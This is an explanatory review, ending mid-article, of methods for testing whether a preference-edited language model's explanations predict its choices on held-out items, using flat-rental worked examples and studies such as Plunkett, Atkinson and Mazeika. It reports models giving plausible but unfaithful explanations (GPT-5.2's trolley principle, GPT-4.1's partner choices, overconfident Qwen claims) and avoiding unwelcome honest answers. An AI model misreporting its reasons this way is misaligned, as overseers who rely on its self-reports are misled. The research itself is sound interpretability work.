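# Testing whether a preference-edited language model's explanations predict its choices on new items

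## What the test asks and why an edited model needs it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can choose between options, such as which of two flats to rent or which of two answers is better. Developers can change those choices by training the model further. When asked why it made a choice, the model will usually give a reason, but that reason may have nothing to do with the choice. One way to check is to show the reason to someone and see whether it helps them predict what the model will choose next.

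Trainers might use example choices to teach a model to like noisy streets most, daylight somewhat less and floor area very little, without ever writing the preference down. The model then chooses between a dim, quiet flat of 90 square metres and a sunny flat of 55 square metres on a busy street. It picks the second and explains that the lively street mattered most, daylight came next and size made little difference. A reader must then guess its choice between two more flats, both of 60 square metres, one dim and on a busy street, the other sunny and quiet.

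The first choice doesn't settle this, since the flat the model picked was both the noisier and the brighter of the two. Most people would take the sunny, quiet flat, and so presumably would the model before its training, so a reader going by common sense guesses that one. A reader who believes the explanation guesses the dim flat on the busy street. If the model does choose the dim flat, the explanation was worth having. If it chooses the sunny one, the explanation led the reader astray, however reasonable it sounded. (A coin toss gets a single pair right half the time, so a real test needs many pairs.)

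The training in this example is a *preference edit*, which is training or another intervention meant to change which options a model chooses. The model is called the *unedited model* before the edit and the *edited model* after it. An *explanation* is the reasons the edited model gives for a choice, here in a sentence or two of prose. The reader is the *predictor*, who can be a person or a second language model; many papers say "simulator". The second pair of flats is a *held-out choice*, a choice on an item that was not used in the edit and does not appear in the explanation the predictor reads. Without that restriction, the model might have memorised the answer in training, or the predictor might copy it from the explanation.

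### Target, behavioural and stated preferences

The *target preferences* are those the trainers meant to instil. The *behavioural preferences* are those an observer infers from the edited model's choices, and the *stated preferences* are those the model reports, as numbers or in words. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, make the same division for models that they trained to choose on behalf of fictitious characters, but write "reported" instead of "stated". Part of this division is much older. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) takes the contrast between stated and revealed preferences from economics and marketing, where researchers have long known that what people say they want often differs from what they choose.

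Any two of the three can differ. The edit may fall short, leaving the model giving more weight to daylight than to noise when the trainers wanted the reverse. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), whose method Atkinson and colleagues adopted, suspect in *Self-Interpretability* that such shortfalls reflect the model's earlier common-sense leanings, such as the assumption that most buyers prefer a larger flat. The edit may also succeed while the model's reports remain inaccurate. At one point in Atkinson and colleagues' training, the model's choices followed the target closely (a correlation of .82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (.25). A model could also, in principle, report the target perfectly and still choose as it did before the edit.

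An explanation should be judged against the preferences the model shows in its choices. Suppose the trainers tried to make the model prioritise noise, but it prioritises daylight instead. The correct explanation is then that daylight came first, and the model is wrong if it names noise, even though that is what its trainers wanted.

The natural check on a preference edit is to offer the model new pairs of options and see whether it picks what the target calls for. This check is necessary because there is little point in testing explanations of a preference that never took hold, but it doesn't test the model's stated preferences. A model could choose as intended on a thousand new pairs of flats yet attribute every choice to ceiling height, and the trainers could not discover this from the choices alone. Asking the model about its preferences without observing its choices is no better. *AI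 Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that most studies of what language models prefer elicit stated preferences, in which a model names an option and faces no consequences. That study instead had twenty models carry out the tasks they picked.

A model's reports about itself matter because people cannot always observe its choices. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) point out in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Atkinson and colleagues add that some behaviour is too rare to observe reliably and some outputs are too long for a person to follow. In such cases people will rely on what the model tells them about itself, so it makes sense to test those reports first where the choices are easy to collect.

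### Faithful and plausible explanations

When people read a model's explanations and rate how good they are, they are judging how convincing the explanations are. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this *plausibility* and distinguish it from *faithfulness*, which is how well an explanation matches what the model's decisions depend on. People can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not have needed the explanation. Their worst case is a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the convincing reasons given with it for the model's actual reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees and that explanations are almost never perfectly faithful.

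Rating explanations by how sensible they sound is misleading when the model has been edited. Light, space and quiet are sensible-sounding reasons to rent a flat, but the edit in the example made the model prefer noisy flats. A rater may well mark down an accurate explanation from that model because it sounds strange, while a false one about the pleasant light gets full marks.

Ordinary models sometimes give convincing reasons that mislead. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, a dilemma in which a vehicle would kill four men if it carried straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to carry straight on, and explained that with equal numbers on both sides it followed a principle of "not taking active measures". That is a respectable position in ethics, and it implies that the vehicle should still go straight if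 the men and women are swapped. When the researchers swapped them, the model chose to swerve into the men. All five models used as predictors had guessed wrong after reading the explanation. Claude Opus 4.5, made by Anthropic, did much the same on this question.

### Counterfactual simulatability

A second question exposed GPT-5.2. The general idea is called *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well an explanation of one output lets a predictor infer the model's outputs on other inputs. "Counterfactual" here only means an input that differs from the one the model explained. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about birds. Asked whether eagles can fly, a model answers yes and explains that all birds can fly. A reader who relies on this explanation will expect the model to say yes about penguins too. The explanation is false about birds,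 but it still gives the reader true information about the model if, and only if, the model does say yes about penguins.

In their example of a failure, by contrast, the explanation's facts are unobjectionable, but it poorly predicts the model's other answers. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. Readers would expect the same model to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it did not.

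Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two exercises of this kind in 2017. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person works out what would have to change in the input to get a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, turned the second exercise into the prediction task that researchers use now, in which people guess a classifier's output on an edited input before and after seeing an explanation. They believed they were the first to measure counterfactual simulation. Chen and colleagues then applied the task to free-text explanations.

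These experiments also bear on whether ratings of explanations could replace prediction tests. Hase and Bansal had their participants, 32 undergraduates, score each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". They found no evidence that higher scores went with more correct guesses. For text, a rise in score from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so there could still be a modest effect. Chen and colleagues compared sets of four explanations for the same question, from two models each prompted in two ways. They found almost no correlation between how plausible people judged an explanation and how often it led to correct predictions (+0.012 on one measure and +0.021 on another). Noisy ratings cannot easily explain this, since the raters' plausibility judgements correlated with each other at nearly 0.4. The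 models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the specific numbers are out of date.

By contrast, *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility, as scored by GPT-4o, and a measure of faithfulness based on interventions inside the model, though it warns that the sample is small. The two results may be compatible, because the 2024 correlation seems to come largely from comparing models, with the larger and better-trained ones doing well on both measures. A better model can give explanations that are more convincing and more faithful on average, even if the more convincing of two explanations for the same question is no more likely to be faithful. Someone testing a single edited model can compare only that model's explanations, so a correlation across models is of little help.

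An explanation's faithfulness is also distinct from its usefulness for prediction. Chen and colleagues note that a printout of a model's raw weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to a human predictor. Inferring faithfulness from good predictions also requires an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find underlying much of this literature, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Bad predictions are stronger evidence, because if an explanation implies choices the model does not make, and the predictor has not misread it, something in the explanation is wrong. Mayne and colleagues adopt the practical principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model does on related inputs. By that standard, the explanations from all 18 unedited models they tested had some value, raising predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage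 points.

### What the edit adds

Mayne and colleagues had no independent record of why their models answered as they did, and nobody has one for an ordinary model. But an experimenter who edits a model chooses the target preferences and can confirm from the model's choices how far it adopted them. Plunkett and colleagues drew the target preferences at random, so a model choosing condos on behalf of Macbeth was as likely to learn to prefer small ones with low ceilings as large ones with high ceilings. The training examples never stated the preference.

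The randomness deals with a problem that is hard to remove in ordinary models. Atkinson and colleagues found that all but the smallest of their unedited models reported their own preferences better than chance, and they suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports. A predictor has common sense too, so with an ordinary model the choice, the explanation and the prediction may all agree simply because they follow what most people would want. Their agreement is then weak evidence that the model can report on itself. Common sense would not lead a predictor to expect an edited model to choose the dim flat on the busy street.

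An ordinary model's explanation might be wrong in any number of ways. The edit also suggests a specific error to test for, which is that the explanation may still describe the preferences the model had before. The experimenter can check this by putting the same questions to the unedited model. Plunkett and colleagues did so, and the unedited model's answers were almost unrelated to the preferences that guided the edited model's choices. The experimenter can also pick held-out items on which the old and new preferences favor different options, as they do for the last pair of flats. This works less well when the edit has only partly succeeded, because the edited model's preferences are then a mixture of old and new, and an explanation based on the old ones is partly right.

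Nobody seems to have run the whole test yet. Plunkett et al. and Atkinson et al. asked edited models for numerical weights and compared these with weights estimated from the models' choices, without using a predictor. Chen et al. and Mayne et al. gave predictors free-text explanations, but these came from unedited models.

To run the test, the experimenter edits the model and works out from its choices which preferences it now has. The experimenter then has the model choose on some items and explain its choices, and sets other items aside. For each of these held-out items, a predictor guesses the edited model's choice twice, first knowing only an earlier item and the model's choice on it, then also knowing the model's explanation of that choice. The experimenter has the edited model make the held-out choices and counts how many the predictor got right each time. The difference in accuracy,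 called the *simulatability gain*, measures how much the explanations helped the predictor.

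## Editing the preferences and measuring the choices that result

The experimenter must first decide where the target preferences come from. Plunkett and colleagues drew theirs at random, which makes them almost impossible to guess. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, took theirs from the votes of a simulated citizen assembly. Preferences from an assembly are closer to what a developer might want from a real model, but they are also much easier to guess.

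### Random attribute weights

Plunkett and colleagues edited two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They set up 100 characters, each of whom shops for one kind of product. For example, Macbeth shops for condos, Thor for refrigerators, and Jason Bourne for central vacuum systems. Each kind of product has five attributes, and the two options in a choice always differ on all five. For vacuum systems, the attributes are suction power, noise, dirt capacity, hose reach and filtration. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. Characters want more of an attribute with a positive weight, want less of one with a negative weight, and hardly care about one with a weight near zero.

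The researchers determined each character's choice between two options by putting every attribute on a common scale, multiplying each value by its weight and picking the option with the higher total. They did this for 50 pairs per character and fine-tuned both models on the resulting 5,000 examples. Each example names the character, lists the attributes of both options and gives the letter of the chosen one. The examples don't include the weights, so the models have to learn from 50 choices that Jason Bourne, for example, prefers weak suction and a long hose.

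Using many characters lets one model have 100 unrelated preferences, so the result doesn't depend on a single preference that happened to work well. But these preferences may not be the model's own, since it may learn what Macbeth buys in the same way it learns any other fact about Macbeth. The test still works, because the predictor guesses choices that the model makes in the same role. If so, however, a good score would show only that the model can explain the choices it makes for Macbeth, which is narrower than explaining its own.

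Atkinson and colleagues repeated the edit on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional weights, called a low-rank adapter. The experimenter can switch the adapter off to compare the edited model with the original.

### The flats in numbers

We can now assign numbers to the flats from the earlier example, except that the trainers now want daylight to come first and noise second. Suppose the unedited model's weights are 20 for daylight, 30 for quiet and 80 for area, and the target weights are 70, −40 and 10. Daylight ranges from 0 to 10 hours, the quiet rating from 0 to 10, and area from 30 to 130 square metres. The dim, quiet flat has 2 hours of daylight, a quiet rating of 9 and an area of 90 square metres. The sunny flat on the busy street has 8 hours, a rating of 2 and 55 square metres. With each attribute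 rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the scores are as follows.

| Flat | Light | Quiet | Area | Score with unedited weights | Score with target weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim, quiet, large | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 79 | −16 |
| Sunny, noisy, small | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 42 | 50.5 |

With the target weights, the sunny flat scores 70 × 0.8 − 40 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.25 = 56 − 8 + 2.5 = 50.5, and the dim flat scores 14 − 36 + 6 = −16. A model that has fully adopted these weights therefore chooses the sunny flat. The unedited model chooses the dim one, mostly because of its size.

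If the edited model chooses the sunny flat, that is only weak evidence that the edit worked. Suppose training moved the weights only halfway, to 45 for light, −5 for quiet and 45 for area. The sunny flat still wins, by 46.25 to 31.5, although this model gives area as much weight as light and gives quiet almost none. An explanation that ranked light far above area would be right about the fully edited model but wrong about this one, and this pair of flats can't be used to distinguish them because both models choose the sunny flat.

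The other pair from the earlier example, two flats of 60 square metres, is no longer a diagnostic item, meaning one on which the unedited and target preferences lead to opposite choices. The new target favours the sunny, quiet flat over the dim, noisy one by 23 to 9, and the unedited weights favour the same flat.

### Utility control

Mazeika and colleagues call their edit *utility control*. A *utility* is a number, estimated from a model's choices, for how much the model favours an outcome. The model says which option it would prefer, and the options are short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", rather than sets of attributes that can be weighted.

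They took 373 such outcomes and paired them into 12,746 questions. For each question they simulated six citizens by giving a large model, Llama 3.3 70B, profiles drawn from US census data (age, occupation, income, state and so on), with a party affiliation added at random. Each simulated citizen voted for one of the two outcomes. If four of the six preferred the first, its target probability was 4/6.

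The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to give each answer with the assembly's probability. For a question on which a share $p$ of the citizens chose the first outcome, the training minimises

$$-p \log P(\text{first}) - (1-p)\log P(\text{second}),$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gives to each answer. The loss is smallest when the model's probability equals $p$, so the model should learn to be undecided where the citizens were split. A second term in the loss penalises changes to the model's internal activations on ordinary text, to keep the edit from damaging its general abilities.

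The researchers trained on 10,196 of the questions and kept 2,550 for testing. On the test questions, the unedited model agreed with the majority of the assembly 73.2% of the time and the edited model 90.6%. They split the data by question, not by outcome, so each of the 373 outcomes came up about 55 times in training on average. The 90.6% agreement therefore shows that the edit carries over to new pairings of outcomes used in training, but it is little evidence that the edit carries over to outcomes that were not.

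The unedited model's accuracy of 73.2% matters more for testing explanations. That model already gave the assembly's answer to almost three in four questions, so the target was largely what common sense would suggest. The two accuracies imply that the edited and unedited models gave the same answer to between 64% and 83% of the test questions. A predictor could be right that often without any explanation, by guessing what the unedited model would answer. A language model might predict even better, because a language model also simulated the American "citizens" and their preferences.

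A common-sense guess agrees with a target based on random weights only half the time on average, so random weights are the better choice for testing whether a model can explain a preference that nobody could have guessed. They also give the experimenter a short list of numbers to check the explanation against. However, few people will need to know why a model has such preferences, for example for weak vacuum cleaners. Utility control suits a developer who has changed a model's values and wants to know whether its account of them can be trusted, but the experimenter then has to concentrate on questions where the edit changed the answer.

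### Working back from choices to preferences

To find the behavioural preferences, the experimenter has to work backwards from the edited model's choices. With attributes, the standard tool is logistic regression. For each pair, take the difference between the two options on each attribute, scaled as before. For the sunny flat minus the dim one, the differences are 0.6 for light, −0.7 for quiet and −0.35 for area. The regression assumes that

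$$P(\text{sunny flat}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + w_3 d_3)}},$$

where the $d$'s are the differences and the $w$'s the weights to be found, and looks for the weights that best fit the choices. If the model keeps taking the brighter flat even when it is smaller and noisier, the estimated weight on light will be large.

Plunkett and colleagues had each edited model make 50 new choices for every character, each in a separate conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They then used these choices to estimate five weights per character. Their evidence that the edit worked is the correlation between the estimated and target weights across all characters, which was .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o mini.

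Atkinson and colleagues refined the regression by using the probability the model gave to each letter, which an experimenter can read from an open model. These probabilities show how close each decision was, which the one-letter answer does not. A choice made with 98% probability reveals more about the preferences than one made with 52%. The researchers entered each choice in the regression twice, once as a choice of A and once as a choice of B, and weighted the two entries by the model's probabilities. If the edited model gives the sunny flat 80%, that flat counts as chosen with weight 0.8 and as rejected with weight 0.2. They estimated each character's five preference weights from only 16 decisions, which would be weak evidence if each were recorded only as A or B.

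Neither version recovers the strength of the preferences very well, because a model that always picks the option with the higher score makes the same choices whether its weights are large or enormous. Both groups therefore keep the estimates small, one with a prior that favours small weights and the other with a penalty on large ones. Only the relative sizes of the weights mean much, and Atkinson and colleagues rescale each set so that the largest weight is 100 or −100, which would turn the flat target into 100, −57 and 14.

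In the flat example, the half-edited model keeps half of its old preference, yet its weights (45, −5, 45) correlate with the target (70, −40, 10) at .84, the same figure that Plunkett and colleagues report. This is partly luck, because the example has only three weights, while their figure rests on 500. Their correlation must also fall short of 1 partly because of noise from estimating five weights from 50 choices. Still, a correlation can be high even when a particular weight is badly off, and a correlation pooled over 100 characters can be high even when the edit failed altogether for a few of them. It seems safer to check each character separately and drop those with poor results. Atkinson and colleagues did this for one experiment, keeping only models whose estimated weights correlated with the target at .9 or more.

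That is a reasonable bar, since all five sizes of Qwen3 trained, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, eventually reached about .9. Even very small models can learn to make the right choices, though most of them could not report the preferences behind those choices.

### Preferences without attributes

Regression needs attributes, and "You receive a kayak" has none. Mazeika and colleagues instead used a *Thurstonian* model, which gives each outcome its own utility and allows that utility to fluctuate from one occasion to the next. The utility of outcome $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, take the gap between their means and divide it by the combined spread of the two utilities:

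$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The language model should then prefer $x$ with probability $\Phi(z)$. The function $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. If the kayak has a mean of 1.0, a pet parrot has a mean of 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, then $z$ is 0.6 and the language model should choose the kayak about 73% of the time. Fitting the statistical model involves finding the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

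The Thurstonian model makes no assumption about why one outcome is preferred to another, so it cannot score an outcome that was never in a comparison. Regression can score a new flat from its estimated weights for light, quiet and area, but it assumes that the effects of these attributes add up. A language model that ignored noise in large flats but not in small ones would break this assumption, and the estimated weights would be a compromise that fits neither group of flats.

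Both methods also have to correct for models that favour one answer letter. Mazeika and colleagues put every question in both orders and averaged the answers. They found that when a model had no clear preference, it often gave the same letter in either order, usually "A" for GPT-4o and "B" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They interpret this as indifference, which averaging turns into an even split. In support of this reading, utilities fitted to the averaged answers predicted held-out choices markedly better. *AI Revealed Preferences* randomises the order and estimates the letter habit as a separate term, which was large in several models, but it counts the resulting circular preferences (X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X) as incoherent whatever their cause. Asking in both orders also matters when testing explanations, because if swapping two flats changes the answer, no explanation in terms of light and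 noise could have predicted it.

Estimated preferences summarise what a model chooses, but the model may not make its choices by weighing anything. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) states that its estimates describe observable behaviour, not the internal mechanism. It also asks models for their beliefs and estimates their utilities alongside, to separate bad preferences from mistaken beliefs as reasons for an unwelcome choice. The distinction hardly matters for the flats, because the prompt states how noisy each one is. It matters more for the assembly's questions. A model that prefers not to see interest rates rise may dislike the rise itself or may expect it to cause unemployment, and an explanation could be right about the model's preferences but wrong about its beliefs, or the reverse.

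### Which choices count as behaviour

In all of these tests, the model answers with one letter, and the answer has no consequences. Several 2026 studies, mostly of models without any preference edit, examined whether the preferences in such answers also appear when more depends on the choice.

One way to give a choice consequences is to make the model do the task it picked, as *AI Revealed Preferences* did with twenty models. One experiment offered two versions of the same task, one always twice as long as the other. Three of the tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and three were creative, such as writing crossword clues. At the same output length, models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference grew with capability. The difference correlated with a general intelligence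 index at .83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and at .58 among the nine that never do, though the second correlation could be due to chance (p = .10).

In a second experiment, each model saw 900 pairs of Quora-style questions and answered the one it chose from each pair. The models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers estimated that the models would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time. A third experiment used 720 pairs of professional tasks, and the researchers stopped the model's work after 300 tokens, a few paragraphs, without telling it beforehand.

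These preferences are interesting for a test of explanations because developers do not seem to have trained them in on purpose, and a model may not report, unless asked, that it skipped a question to avoid giving bad news. The design is less informative about whether hypothetical choices can be trusted, because the models had to perform whatever they picked and the experiments do not show how many would have picked differently if the choice had been hypothetical. It is also debatable whether sorting 160 words is a burden to a language model as it is to a person.

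A harder test is whether a model will work for what it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. One version of the prompt named an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other named one from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two texts without knowing which prompt had produced each.

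The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of 8,400 such pairs (95% confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The judges were able to detect better work, because texts written when the model was urged to do its best won 76.8% of comparisons. The sponsor's cause did have some effect on the models, since texts written when the money would go to something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts written with no cause attached. The preferred outcome's text did not win more often when the difference in utility was larger, or when the researchers let the models reason first, which they tried on the essays.

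Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences in these rankings do not act as incentives. This seems right for the incentives they offered, but a promise from an imaginary sponsor is a weak incentive, and a person can consistently prefer one charity to another and still write equally good essays for both. Zhou and Ackerman also describe an earlier study by Slama and colleagues (2026), in which preferences predicted models' donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks. Preferences may carry over to other kinds of choice more readily than to effort.

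Preferences estimated from one kind of choice do not always carry over to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared one-off decisions of the kind economists use to measure preferences with moves in strategic games. Preferences estimated from the one-off decisions gave more weight to the partner's payoff and to the environment than those estimated from the games. The environmental weight was high in the one-off decisions for every model tested and substantially lower in the games.

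The only such figures for an edited model come from Mazeika and colleagues. They asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, and counted how often its answer was the option with the highest utility in its forced A-or-B choices. Llama 3.1 8B named that option 36.6% of the time before the edit and 30.0% after it. They describe this as mostly preserved, and the edit did little harm, but the edited model's open answers usually differed from the option its forced choices ranked highest. The largest unedited models named the highest-ranked option over 60% of the time.

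An experimenter testing explanations should begin with held-out choices in the same format as those the model explained. It would also be useful to test another format, for instance by giving the edited model a list of flats and having it write to the landlord of the one it chooses. The experimenter should score those choices separately and use them to make a separate estimate of the model's preferences. If the model explains its A-or-B choices by a preference for noisy streets and then writes to the landlord of a quiet flat, the explanation may have been false, or it may have been true of the A-or-B choices but the preference did not affect the letters.

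## Asking the edited model for its reasons

Once the experimenter knows which preferences the edited model acts on, they ask the model to explain them. The answer depends a good deal on how the experimenter asks, so they have to decide what an explanation should cover, what form it should take, and whether the model gives it before choosing, after choosing or in a separate conversation.

### One choice or a general statement

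Most prediction tests, including those of Mayne and colleagues and *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), use explanations of a single choice. These explanations concern something the model did, and they are the kind chatbot users usually see. But they cover only the factors that mattered in that choice. If both flats have 60 square metres, an accurate explanation can leave out floor area, and the predictor then has no information about how the model would choose between two flats that differ mainly in size.

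A general statement, such as "I want daylight above all, I like noisy streets and I hardly care about size", applies to any pair of flats, so the experimenter can use it for hundreds of items without collecting a new explanation for each. But even a thousand predictions from one statement test only that statement, so the experimenter should collect several. General statements work less well after utility control, because no short summary could cover kayaks, poverty rates and interest rates.

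A model may also endorse a general principle that it doesn't follow. *Alignment Revisited* tested this on ordinary models with 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. The researchers asked each question in ten paraphrases and counted how often the model endorsed the principle. They then gave the model concrete scenarios, changing one factor at a time, and counted how often its choice followed the principle. A model that endorsed a principle in nine of the ten paraphrases but followed it in half the scenarios would have a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1's deviation ranged from 0.203 on fairness questions to 0.617 on reciprocity questions.

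In one case, GPT-4.1 agreed that people put looks before money when they choose a partner. It chose a very attractive woman over one who earned more when it played a man called Peter, but it chose the man who earned more when it played Kate, a woman as attractive as Peter. It explained that Kate might want a compatible partner and long-term stability, without mentioning gender, the detail the researchers had changed. Someone predicting its choices from this explanation would have expected Peter to choose the higher earner too.

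The averages probably overstate how inaccurate the models' statements were. The question about partners concerns people in general, not the model's own preferences. The study also counts it as a deviation when GPT-4.1 accepts sacrificing one life to save five but won't swerve into two people to save five, though these two answers are consistent. Part of the problem is that a yes-or-no principle is too coarse to predict choices from. For the flats, a general statement should at least give the direction and rough strength of each preference.

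### Free text, rankings or weights

Numeric weights need the least interpretation. The predictor can multiply and add them, and the experimenter can compare them with the weights estimated from the model's choices. But the experimenter has to list the attributes when asking for weights, so if the model decided by the order of the options, it can't report this.

A ranking is easier to produce and read, but it doesn't show how much more one attribute matters than another. With the target weights from the flat example (70 for daylight, −40 for quiet and 10 for area), the correct ranking puts daylight first and noise second. Suppose two flats each have an area of 60 square metres. One gets 6 hours of daylight and has a quiet rating of 8, and the other gets 4 hours and has a rating of 2. Someone who knew only the ranking would probably guess that the model would pick the brighter flat. The fully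 edited model picks the darker one, which scores 23 to the brighter one's 13, because the flats differ three times as much in noise as in light on the common scale.

Free text can include strengths as well as reasons that nobody thought to list, but it can also be too vague to predict from. Suppose the flat-choosing model has picked the sunny, noisy flat of 55 square metres over the dim, quiet one of 90. It might explain its choice like this:

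> I took the second flat mainly because it gets six more hours of daylight. I also like a busy street, which matters to me a bit more than half as much as daylight does. Floor area hardly matters to me, so I didn't mind losing 35 square metres.

Or it might write this instead:

> I took the second flat because it offered the best overall balance. Light, noise and space all matter in a home, and I weighed them carefully before deciding.

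Now the model has to choose between two flats that both get 5 hours of daylight. One has 100 square metres and a quiet rating of 8, and the other has 50 square metres and a quiet rating of 2. A reader of the first explanation will guess the small, noisy flat, and the fully edited model does choose it, by 29 to 10. The second explanation may well be true, but it leaves out whether the model prefers noise and how much weight it gives to space, so its reader has to rely on common sense and guesses the large, quiet flat.

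A specific explanation can also make a reader's predictions worse. The half-edited model from the earlier example, with weights of 45, −5 and 45, would choose the large, quiet flat by 50 to 30.5. If that model gave the first explanation, readers would predict the wrong flat, though they would have predicted correctly from the vague one.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found something similar when it tested open-ended explanations from two Qwen models without a preference edit. The original models' explanations didn't help any of five predictors do better than they did from the transcript alone. After training meant to improve their explanations, the models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and these were often wrong. The new explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, perhaps because a strong predictor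 already guesses well and has more correct guesses to lose. It therefore makes sense to ask the edited model for specific reasons, but not to treat specificity as a sign of accuracy.

An explanation can come from a *feature attribution* method instead of from the model itself. These methods change parts of an input and observe how the output changes to estimate which parts mattered. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, put such attributions into words and compared them with reasons the models wrote. They used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Both questions in a pair were about the same passage. Three open models answered them, and GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to the second question, first without and then with an explanation of its answer to the first. The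 table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words, in a template | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Most influential words, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attributions rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
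| Model's own reasons, written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's own reasoning, written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Whole sentences helped much more than single words, which often lacked the context a predictor needs. The rewriter turned the selected evidence into one fluent sentence, but its explanations added very little, so fluency is again a poor guide to an explanation's usefulness. Simply stating which sentence mattered also helped more than the reasons the models gave after answering.

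These models answered factual questions and had no preference edit, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to choices between flats. But the comparison would be easy to repeat, because the experimenter already has weights estimated from the edited model's choices and can put them into a sentence, such as "The model mainly goes by daylight and prefers noisy streets". If this sentence helps the predictor and the model's own explanation doesn't, the explanation left out information that the predictor could have used.

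### Reasons before or after the choice

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), an earlier study by Hong and Roth, distinguishes *chain-of-thought* explanations, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers, from *post-hoc* explanations, in which it justifies an answer it has already given. Reasoning written before the choice can influence it, so it is more likely to contain the actual reasons. A post-hoc explanation cannot have caused the choice, although it may describe the cause correctly.

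In the table, reasoning before the answer added 18 to 24 points, against 3 to 4.5 for reasons given afterwards. When Hong and Roth gave the predictor Llama's reasoning, the gain was 24.0 points for predicting Llama itself and averaged 18.2 points for predicting the other two models. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage and the questions that would help with any of the models, rather than from knowledge of Llama in particular. In one of their examples, the reasoning nearly reveals the answer by stating that the passage doesn't mention the Office of Eastern Medicine, which is the subject of the question the predictor has to answer.

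When preferences are drawn at random, general reasoning about flats should help the predictor less, because it doesn't show that this model prefers noisy flats. The experimenter can check this by also showing the predictor the unedited model's reasoning. Any gain from that reasoning does not come from knowledge of the edit.

Asking for reasons first may change the choice. If a model trained on one-letter answers writes a paragraph about flats before it chooses, it may revert to common-sense choices, so its preferences when reasoning may differ from those in its one-letter answers. Atkinson and colleagues checked this for their largest Qwen3 model by switching reasoning on after training entirely without it. By the end of training, the choices followed the target about as well as they did without reasoning. The reports also matched the choices fairly well throughout training, without the early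 slump seen when the model answered directly. This is reassuring, but it comes from a single training run.

An experimenter who wants to explain one-letter choices should therefore ask for reasons afterwards and accept that the gains may be small. If the model will reason in normal use, it is better to collect its reasoning before each choice. The model should then also reason before the held-out choices, and the experimenter should re-estimate its preferences from choices made after reasoning.

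### The same conversation or a fresh one

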